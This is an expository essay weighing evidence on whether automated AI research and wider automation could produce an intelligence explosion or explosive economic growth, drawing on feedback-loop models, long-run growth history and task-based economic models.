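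*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic calculates the 26 per cent. The company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic publishes only the totals, so nobody else can check which tasks it counts as automated.

Even if the figure is right, it implies a fairly modest acceleration. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking up any staff time, the same people could spend all their time on the remaining 74 per cent and do it about 1.35 times as fast. To quadruple output this way, AI would have to do three-quarters of the work. The fourfold gain staff reported could still be compatible with the 26 per cent share, because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead.

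Other measures are less informative about research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a program with more lines is not necessarily better. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, which shows how common the tools are, not how much they help. In a more relevant test, Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced people solve in hours or days.

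Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate. An independent estimate would require companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies do so.

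### What could break the loop

All three elasticities can change as AI improves, and most of the likely changes would weaken the loop. The change researchers raise most often is a shortage of compute for experiments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

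Experiments use a great deal of compute. By one estimate, only about 10 per cent of the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If every new idea needs a large test, a company with a million AI researchers will still be limited by how many chips it has to run those tests.

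In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute. They looked at how companies' use of the two changed with their relative prices. If a company readily switches to whichever input has become cheaper, plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. But their estimates range from easy substitution to none.

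If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments are good enough, the obstacle is much less serious. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, but some methods work well only at large scale, and small tests may miss them. Past spending can't show which case will apply, because it doesn't show how small the experiments could have been. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and see which helps, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

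The same uncertainty affects the link from algorithms to capability. In an extreme case the paper describes, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 changes nothing. Real algorithms are less extreme, though a 2025 study found that they have improved faster for large models than for small ones. That could mean that an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. Or researchers may have worked on methods for large models because they expected more compute every year, and would otherwise have found different ones.

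Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research is similar, since a system can change an algorithm and see within hours whether it works better. Biology has no such quick test, so a loop that works well for AI research might produce systems that are much less impressive in other fields.

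Human judgement is harder to measure than chips or data. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Anthropic's test of research choices is some evidence against this, but it covered choosing the next step of a project, which is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

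In the interviews, researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies see unreleased systems, but they also have an interest in the outcome, and the companies tend to attract people who already believe research can be automated. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate most of the progress the companies have since reported, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general think now.

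Finally, AI may speed up only some kinds of research, which creates the kind of single bottleneck Thorstad described. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole method about 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that part can never more than double the method's original efficiency. The company would see a spurt of growth that looked like the start of an explosion and then stopped. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI helps most where results are easy to check. They also think AI will probably accelerate at narrow tasks, such as improving algorithms, before it does so at the broader tasks that make up most of the economy.

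### How fast a fully automated laboratory might go

Chan and colleagues calculate what could happen once AI does all the research, starting with how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and models in a research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. That gives roughly 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the 500,000 figure is uncertain. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

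They take the return to research from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two areas it includes values below 1. They use the average and assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, and find that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

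The 17 months depend on an unusually high value of λ, the exponent that accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Its average is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas λ in the Jones equation is normally at most 1. With the same return but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, and with a λ of 0.6 it would take about three years.

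The calculation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord considers pivotal. By the ninth doubling, software would have to double in efficiency in about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. A company could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

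Tadepalli objects that the Jones equation treats research as a single quantity, so that enough first-year students could do better work than the best researcher in the field. In his model, which does not assume full automation, AI research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Greater capability lets AI do more of these tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. An explosion needs both, because the tasks that still require people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

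He calculates a return for each, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency he gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

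When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

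Anthropic's index gives some reason to doubt that capability is the easier condition. The share of work that Claude does not lead fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a little over a quarter of the rate that Tadepalli's figures imply. At the slower rate, his return for capability would drop from 3.45 to about 1. The comparison is rough, because the index covers what Claude does in practice while his model covers what it could do, and five months is a short time. But a test suite made up mostly of software tasks may well exaggerate how quickly AI can take over a whole laboratory's work. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so his 49 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

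Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also derives a threshold of 1, but with a different method. He asks whether a small extra gain in capability grows or shrinks as it passes from one generation of AI to the next. In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but does not change whether the gain grows or shrinks. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosive loop, and a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

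His model also allows for spillovers between companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each one-unit improvement at one leads to a further gain of 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at its rival, which copies its methods or hires its staff. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, and progress at both accelerates. A calibration that covers only Anthropic could therefore find a loop too weak to sustain itself even though the industry has passed the threshold.

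### The money loop

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of compute. In practice, better AI earns revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better still. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They give a condition for explosive growth when several loops feed one another, stated in terms of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

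To find the eigenvalue, one lists everything that accumulates, such as algorithms, data and chips for various uses, and works out how strongly the growth of each responds to each of the others. If they all increase by about 1 per cent, in whatever proportions reinforce one another best, the amount newly added to each will also rise. The eigenvalue is the percentage rise in these additions divided by the percentage rise in the stocks, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. This can happen even if every separate loop is too weak on its own, just as two companies can pass the threshold together. Chan and colleagues also report, from the same paper, that automating research on both software and hardware fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

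Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI companies by adding the loop inside the laboratory to the loops that run through money. Their rough figures give the laboratory loop a strength of 0.56, so the money loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. If all of that came from buying chips for training, each extra ECI point would have to raise a company's budget by about 7 per cent, which compounds to a threefold increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Revenue at the leading companies has grown about threefold a year, and the 16 points took more than a year, so at first sight the combined loop is already strong enough.

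There are good reasons to doubt it. Better capability explains only part of the growth in revenue, which also came from customers learning to use AI and companies hiring people to sell it. Investors fund most of the companies' spending, and they respond to their expectations as well as to sales. One company can buy more chips at the going price, but when all of them buy more, they push the price up or have to wait for new factories. Electricity and local politics are also obstacles. Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A combined loop well above 1 should also have made progress accelerate visibly, yet Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the money loops, but they expect them to work more slowly than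 the loop inside the laboratory.

The money loop is weaker still for the economy as a whole. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An AI company can multiply its revenue, and the number of chips it can buy, long before AI makes much difference to national output.

The two kinds of loop also compete for chips. A company can use its best model to serve customers, which brings in money, or to do research, which improves the next model. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. One argued that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, and that few customers could pay enough to match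 that saving. A start-up founder replied that holding a model back is expensive for a company that has to raise another $20 billion every year and show its investors growing revenue. The 20 million AI researchers in the calculation for OpenAI would need all the chips the company uses to run its models, including those that now serve paying customers.

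## Accelerating growth in the long-run record

Economists describe a feedback loop in which, for most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced better technology. An AI company that uses its revenue to buy chips for its next model is in a similar loop. Writers who expect explosive growth often cite the long-run record as evidence that the world economy can accelerate, and some have extrapolated from it to estimate when explosive growth would begin.

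### People, ideas and output

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known model of this loop, which has three links.

1. More people have more ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and a plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers use it than if ten do. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.
2. Better technology raises the output of a fixed amount of land.
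3. More output feeds more people. Population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which families just replace themselves.

Together, the links give

population growth rate = (ideas per person × population) ÷ land's share of output

where "ideas per person" is the yearly growth in technology that each person contributes. If land's share is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so growth is hyperbolic.

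Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For each extra billion people, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster. That relationship implies growth of 0.3 per cent a year in 1700, when there were 610 million people, and 1.6 per cent in 1960, when there were 3 billion. The actual rates were 0.3 and 2.0 per cent. Since some other cause might have sped up growth over time, Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, made faster technological progress. This is better evidence that population size affects technological progress, although there were only a handful of such societies and they also differed in other ways.

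The loop can still accelerate growth even if ideas get harder to find. When a 1 per cent improvement in technology brings 3 per cent more people, any return to research above a third is enough, by the same test as for the loop inside an AI company. Even 0.4, the lowest estimate for AI algorithms, would have been enough.

Kremer argues that the acceleration ended because population can only grow so fast. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income when they took time to raise them, and partly because they invested more in education. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Extra output no longer produced extra inventors, and Davidson (2021) argues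 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change can explain both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150.

With AI workers, more output could again lead to more workers, because firms can use output to make them. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers at a constant price, doubling output doubles their number. In the past, extra food led to extra people without anyone planning it, but somebody has to pay for AI workers expecting a return, as in Hanson's investment model.

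### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson reads the same history as separate eras of steady growth, based on these rough figures from IEEE Spectrum, which track population before industrialization and output since.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times |

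A new era of faster growth can begin in a small part of the economy while the rest grows at the old rate. Suppose 99 per cent of an economy doubles every 15 years and the remaining 1 per cent doubles every year. The whole economy grows by about 6 per cent in the first year, which few people would find remarkable. After seven years, the new sector is nearly as large as the old one, and the economy is growing by about 50 per cent a year.

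Hanson projected that another change like the last two would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times, so that the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But his figures give a doubling time of between about three weeks (fifteen years divided by 250) and three months (fifteen years divided by 60).

The likely explanation is in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In its preferred model, the industrial era has a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy is still accelerating towards that rate. Applying the same speed-ups to that figure gives doubling times of 9 to 38 days, or roughly a week to a month. But doubling every 6.3 years means growing by nearly 12 per cent a year, and Roodman reports that world output took 19 years to double up to 2019. Hanson's evidence therefore better supports a range of three weeks to three months. Even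 doubling every three months would multiply output sixteenfold in a year.

The range is also less certain than it looks. Hanson tried a second model, which splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps and implies that the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the second forecast 35-fold growth for the century and the one he preferred forecast 22-fold.

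Hanson's dates for the next change are weaker still. He assumed that each era lasts a similar number of doublings, but some of the resulting dates, such as 1976 and 1996, had already passed. His estimate of around 2075 comes from a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans existed. He later said that the article's opening, in which he "expects" a break larger than the industrial revolution, was bolder than his last draft, in which he wrote only that one "may" follow.

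### Von Foerster's date

One well-known extrapolation has run long enough to test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the idea that crowded animals compete, while people communicate and can cooperate, so a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive. The three electrical engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

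population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose the exact day as a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years, but they did want governments to limit families to little more than two children.

The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average over almost two thousand years. The table compares it with later figures, using Kremer's up to 1990 and the World Bank's for 2023, the latter taken from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

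| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth to the next date: curve | Yearly growth to the next date: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.92% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | – | – |

Population growth fell behind the curve's rate in the 1970s, but population was already so far above the curve that it was still above it in 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. By the late 1990s, population had fallen below the curve. The delay between these two events may be why authors date the break differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s, while Yakovenko, who fitted a new curve, puts it after 2000.

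Population growth slowed because fertility fell as incomes rose, as in Kremer's model. The equation used by von Foerster and his colleagues did not include income, so it could not predict this slowdown, even though it fit two thousand years of data well. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same kind of curve as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation holds only while population is fairly small, so it fails as the date of infinite population approaches.

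Yakovenko's work gives another reason for caution. He found that population followed a slower curve before 1700, which reaches infinity in 3130, and a faster one from 1700 to 2000, which reaches infinity in 2030. Anyone who had extended the trend in 1700 would have missed the effect of the industrial revolution and been wrong by more than a thousand years. Yakovenko now predicts a peak of 8.2 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. His formula makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, but no data yet support the predicted decline.

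### Roodman's model and the quality of the data

David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to extend the record. He used world output since 10,000 BC instead of population, and added random shocks to stand for events like the Black Death. Apart from the shocks, his equation is

growth rate = s × output^B

where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

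Roodman then simulated thousands of possible futures. In the median case output became infinite in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth reaching 30 per cent a year by 2043. Roodman calculated the probability that output never explodes as 1 in 10^69. This probability depends on the equation being right, and he did not believe that output could become infinite. He took the result as a reason to keep a wide range of futures in mind.

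Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The industrial revolution was so sharp a break that the random shocks in his model could not explain it, which favours Hanson's separate eras over one smooth curve.

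Roodman accepted this possibility in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, but he pointed out that separate eras may have the same outcome. If the next era doubles output every few days, the one after it could begin within days and double output every few seconds. This follows only if eras keep arriving after a similar number of doublings, and two transitions can hardly establish that pattern.

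A more basic objection is that nobody measured ancient output. Roodman got his figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, the income assumed for bare subsistence. Hanson took most of his series from DeLong (1998), who derived early output from population estimates that Kremer had used. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman therefore relied on much of the same evidence, so their agreement that growth sped up does not count as three separate confirmations.

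Errors in that evidence can greatly change the implied growth rates. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000, which implies growth of 0.04 per cent a year. If the true population in the year 1 was twice Kremer's figure, population fell over those thousand years, and if it was half his figure, population grew two and a half times as fast as the table implies. Kremer partly answered this problem by arguing that random errors tend to hide a link between population and growth. When historians underestimate population in one year, the low figure is followed by apparently fast growth, the opposite of what his model predicts. This argument helps to defend the general acceleration, but it can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. Roodman himself wrote that the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than informal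 argument.

### Slower growth since about 1970

The best-measured part of the record is also evidence against accelerating growth. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed life in rich countries between about 1870 and 1970, and that such changes can happen only once. Measured US productivity has grown more slowly since then, apart from a revival around 2000.

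Growth in world output also accelerated and then slowed. In the series quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1900 took 40 years, the one ending in 1960 took 20 and the one ending in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. If growth had accelerated smoothly, each doubling would have been shorter than the last.

Gordon's evidence is a strong argument against expecting growth to accelerate simply because it has before, but a weaker one against the idea that AI could accelerate it. Kremer's model already predicts a slowdown once extra output stops producing extra people, and that slowdown can't show what would happen if firms could make researchers. Long pauses have also ended before. World population was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, but three centuries later it was growing faster than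 at any time before in Kremer's table.

Economic growth has sped up at least twice, with farming and with industry, so the rate of the past century is not a natural limit. But these accelerations do not make a third inevitable, and a third would need its own cause. If that cause is machines bought with economic output, the machines must be able to do enough of the economy's work to speed up growth, which has not been tested in any earlier period.

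## Automation and bottlenecks in the whole economy

Growth theory gives a fairly simple answer for an economy in which machines do all the work. If people still do part of it, the answer depends on how well cheap machine output can substitute for scarce human work. Economists disagree about that and about how soon machines could do the rest.

### When machines do all the work

A farmer's second tractor adds little if she is the only driver. If machines can also drive, repair and build tractors, these diminishing returns disappear, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Economists call this an AK model, because output equals capital (K) times the amount that each unit of capital produces (A). Capital grows by what people save minus what wears out, so

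growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose machines do all the work, people save and invest 30 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out every year. If each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year, growth is 10 − 5, or 5 per cent a year, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. If each dollar of capital produces a whole dollar a year, growth is 30 − 5, or 25 per cent. The difference comes entirely from output per unit of capital, so anyone who expects full automation to cause explosive growth needs a reason to think that machines will quickly produce enough to pay for more machines.

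A third is close to the figure for rich economies today, but people do much of the work there. Machines would have to do that work too, which would lower the figure unless the machines replacing people were cheap compared with what they produced.

The saving rate might not stay at 30 per cent either. With no wages to pay, owners would receive everything the machines made, a return of about 28 per cent a year after depreciation even in the slower case. In Hanson's investment model, savers who expect growth of 5 per cent want a return of only about 8 per cent, so they would save more. With his values for impatience and risk aversion, they would keep raising their saving rate until growth reached about 25 per cent and they were investing nine-tenths of output. Hardly any society would choose to live on a tenth of its output, but a saving rate well above 30 per cent is plausible at such returns.

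Growth would accelerate if the machines also kept improving. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a finite date. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II.

If machines make all goods and technical progress is steady, the result is a Type I explosion. If progress raises output per unit of capital by 2 per cent a year, growth in the slower case starts at 7 per cent and takes about sixty years to reach 30 per cent. Machines that do all the research can produce a Type II explosion even if people still make all the goods, provided the return to research is above 1, the same condition as in the Jones equation.

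### When people still do some of it

Now suppose that machines make nine-tenths of the economy's tasks ten times as productive, measuring tasks by what people spend on them, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At that elasticity, total output is

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1) = 5.3 times its original level

If productivity in the nine-tenths becomes unlimited, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten times its original level. It can't rise further because the remaining tenth has not improved.

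The unimproved tasks also become expensive. After the tenfold improvement, people spend 53 per cent of their income on them, compared with 10 per cent before. The economist William Baumol described this "cost disease" in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their share of the economy fell, and the share of services that were hard to improve rose. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

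The limit of ten assumes that everyone stays in the same job, but some of the people and equipment no longer needed for the improved tasks would move to the remaining tenth. If they could do that work as well as the people already doing it, the limit would be much higher.

| Productivity gain in nine-tenths of tasks | Output if nothing moves | Output if people and equipment move freely |
|---|---|---|
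| 10 times | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 28 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

Real economies lie between the two columns, because a former programmer may take years to become an electrician and may never become a good nurse. The bottleneck is therefore much tighter soon after a sudden burst of automation than a generation later.

Automation also reduces the number of bottlenecks as it spreads. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, but growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of income. The few tasks left to people are so expensive compared with machine-made goods that most spending goes to them. This could explain how two centuries of automation coexisted with fairly steady growth and a stable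 division of income in the twentieth century.

But this result depends on the pace of automation. In another of their simulations, capital's share of income stays constant while growth keeps accelerating. They say economists don't yet know enough to choose between such assumptions, so the model shows that steady growth is possible but not that it is likely.

### Conditions for an explosion

Aghion and colleagues' results can be arranged by how easily tasks substitute for one another.

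| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | What machines do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Some fixed fraction of tasks | No explosion |
| Below 1 | All production of goods, with continuing technical progress | Type I |
| Below 1 | All research, with a return to research above 1 | Type II |
| Exactly 1 | A large enough fraction of both goods production and research | Type II |
| Above 1, in research | No automation needed | Type II under fairly general conditions |

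The row for an elasticity of exactly 1 is the most surprising, because people could still be doing half the work in factories and laboratories when incomes became infinite. The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof, but the result still holds.

The last row gives them a reason to doubt that the elasticity is above 1. If equipment could replace researchers that easily, ordinary investment would make growth explode even without AI. That argument rules out elasticities above 1 but doesn't show how far below 1 the elasticity is, and an elasticity of 0.9 allows much larger gains than one of 0.3.

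They also examine what an intelligence explosion would do to the rest of the economy. Suppose AI becomes unlimited at cognitive tasks but not at physical ones. If physical tasks are essential, which they think nobody would dispute, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if AI can also invent ways to make physical work far more productive.

Physical laws might prevent that second step. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. But if machines can build more power stations cheaply, output can keep growing without further efficiency gains until fuel, land or materials run short. Aghion and colleagues accept that the economy could then behave like an AK model.

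Their last objection concerns incentives. Suppose each innovation has one step that machines can do and a second that needs human researchers. Faster machines shorten the first step, so the next innovation arrives sooner and firms have less time to profit from the last one before it becomes obsolete. If innovations followed one another with no delay, the private return to human research would fall to zero and growth would fade. The argument applies only while the second step still needs humans. It describes partial automation well, but if AI did both steps, growth would not depend on the pay of human researchers.

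### Weak links in the American record

Whether bottlenecks matter in practice is partly a question about history. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure them with US data, using preliminary figures that may still change. They call tasks that limit total output "weak links". Their formula for making some tasks infinitely productive, while everything else stays the same, is

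output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. They apply it to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, and to all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely, which they put at a third.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
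|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, so infinitely productive cognitive work would make the country less than a fifth richer. The formula also assumes that people and equipment stay in their current tasks. If those released from cognitive work could do the other two-thirds of tasks equally well, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent. Even then, output would rise only once, and growth would not continue unless something else improved.

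Their history of automation starts with a firm choosing between a worker and a machine for a task. The firm switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. In US private business, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. After twenty years at that rate, the machine would do the task for about half what a worker would cost.

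They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would soon have made little difference, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth. This fairly directly supports the idea that bottlenecks matter, but it also shows that automation has kept removing them.

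The evidence is weaker than these precise numbers make it seem. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over. It estimated that the automated share of tasks in private business was a third in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as the tool estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding largely disappears.

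They model a future in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run the model twice, first with machines improving at the rate seen in private business as a whole, then at the rate seen in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
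| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Weak links slow growth in both futures. The difference between the futures comes from how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks, not from weak links, since the elasticity is 0.3 in both columns.

In the slower future, a measure of the economy's feedback is 0.95, where anything above 1 would make growth explode. Growth would eventually approach 19 per cent a year, but too slowly for anyone alive now to see it. By Jones and Tonetti's shortcut, the measure would reach 1 if the yearly automation rate rose only from 1.7 to 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks.

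In the faster future, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, a rate the United States did not reach in any year from 2022 to 2024. The dates hold only if the break with the past has already happened, and a later break would postpone them. Jones and Tonetti treat the two futures as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

They also vary what happens to the last human tasks. Machines may eventually do everything, people may always do 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the slower future, growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second. But all three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

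### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus designed his tests to detect an approaching economic singularity from existing statistics. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. If information can easily replace labour, energy and materials, the economy will shift towards information as it gets cheaper, and growth will rise. If it can't, further progress in computing will eventually make no difference to growth.

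The test of consumer demand is whether people spend more or less in total on a product as it gets cheaper. If its price halves and people buy 50 per cent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it than before. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more. Nordhaus imagines an economy with two products, information and handicrafts. If people spend less on information as it gets cheaper, handicrafts eventually take nearly all spending, and growth falls to the slow rate at which craft work improves. If they spend more on it, growth approaches the fast rate of the information industry, an outcome he calls "growth euphoria".

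He compared price and spending changes for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories that became cheaper generally took a smaller share of spending, which means that people did not switch to them readily enough for growth to accelerate. The comparison assumes that technology, not changing tastes, caused the price changes, and the strength of the pattern varied between periods. Even if people had switched readily enough, this would not have produced a singularity, because growth driven by demand can't exceed that of the fastest-improving industry.

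The other tests concern production. Futurism reports that the signs he looked for include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods. In the year before a singularity, productivity should be growing faster than in earlier decades, but in the data its growth was slowing. The capital share should approach 100 per cent because information capital does more and more of the production, so one can extend its trend to estimate when it would get there.

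The published version appeared in 2021. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of it, counts seven tests, of which five failed and two were compatible with a singularity, but not within 100 years.

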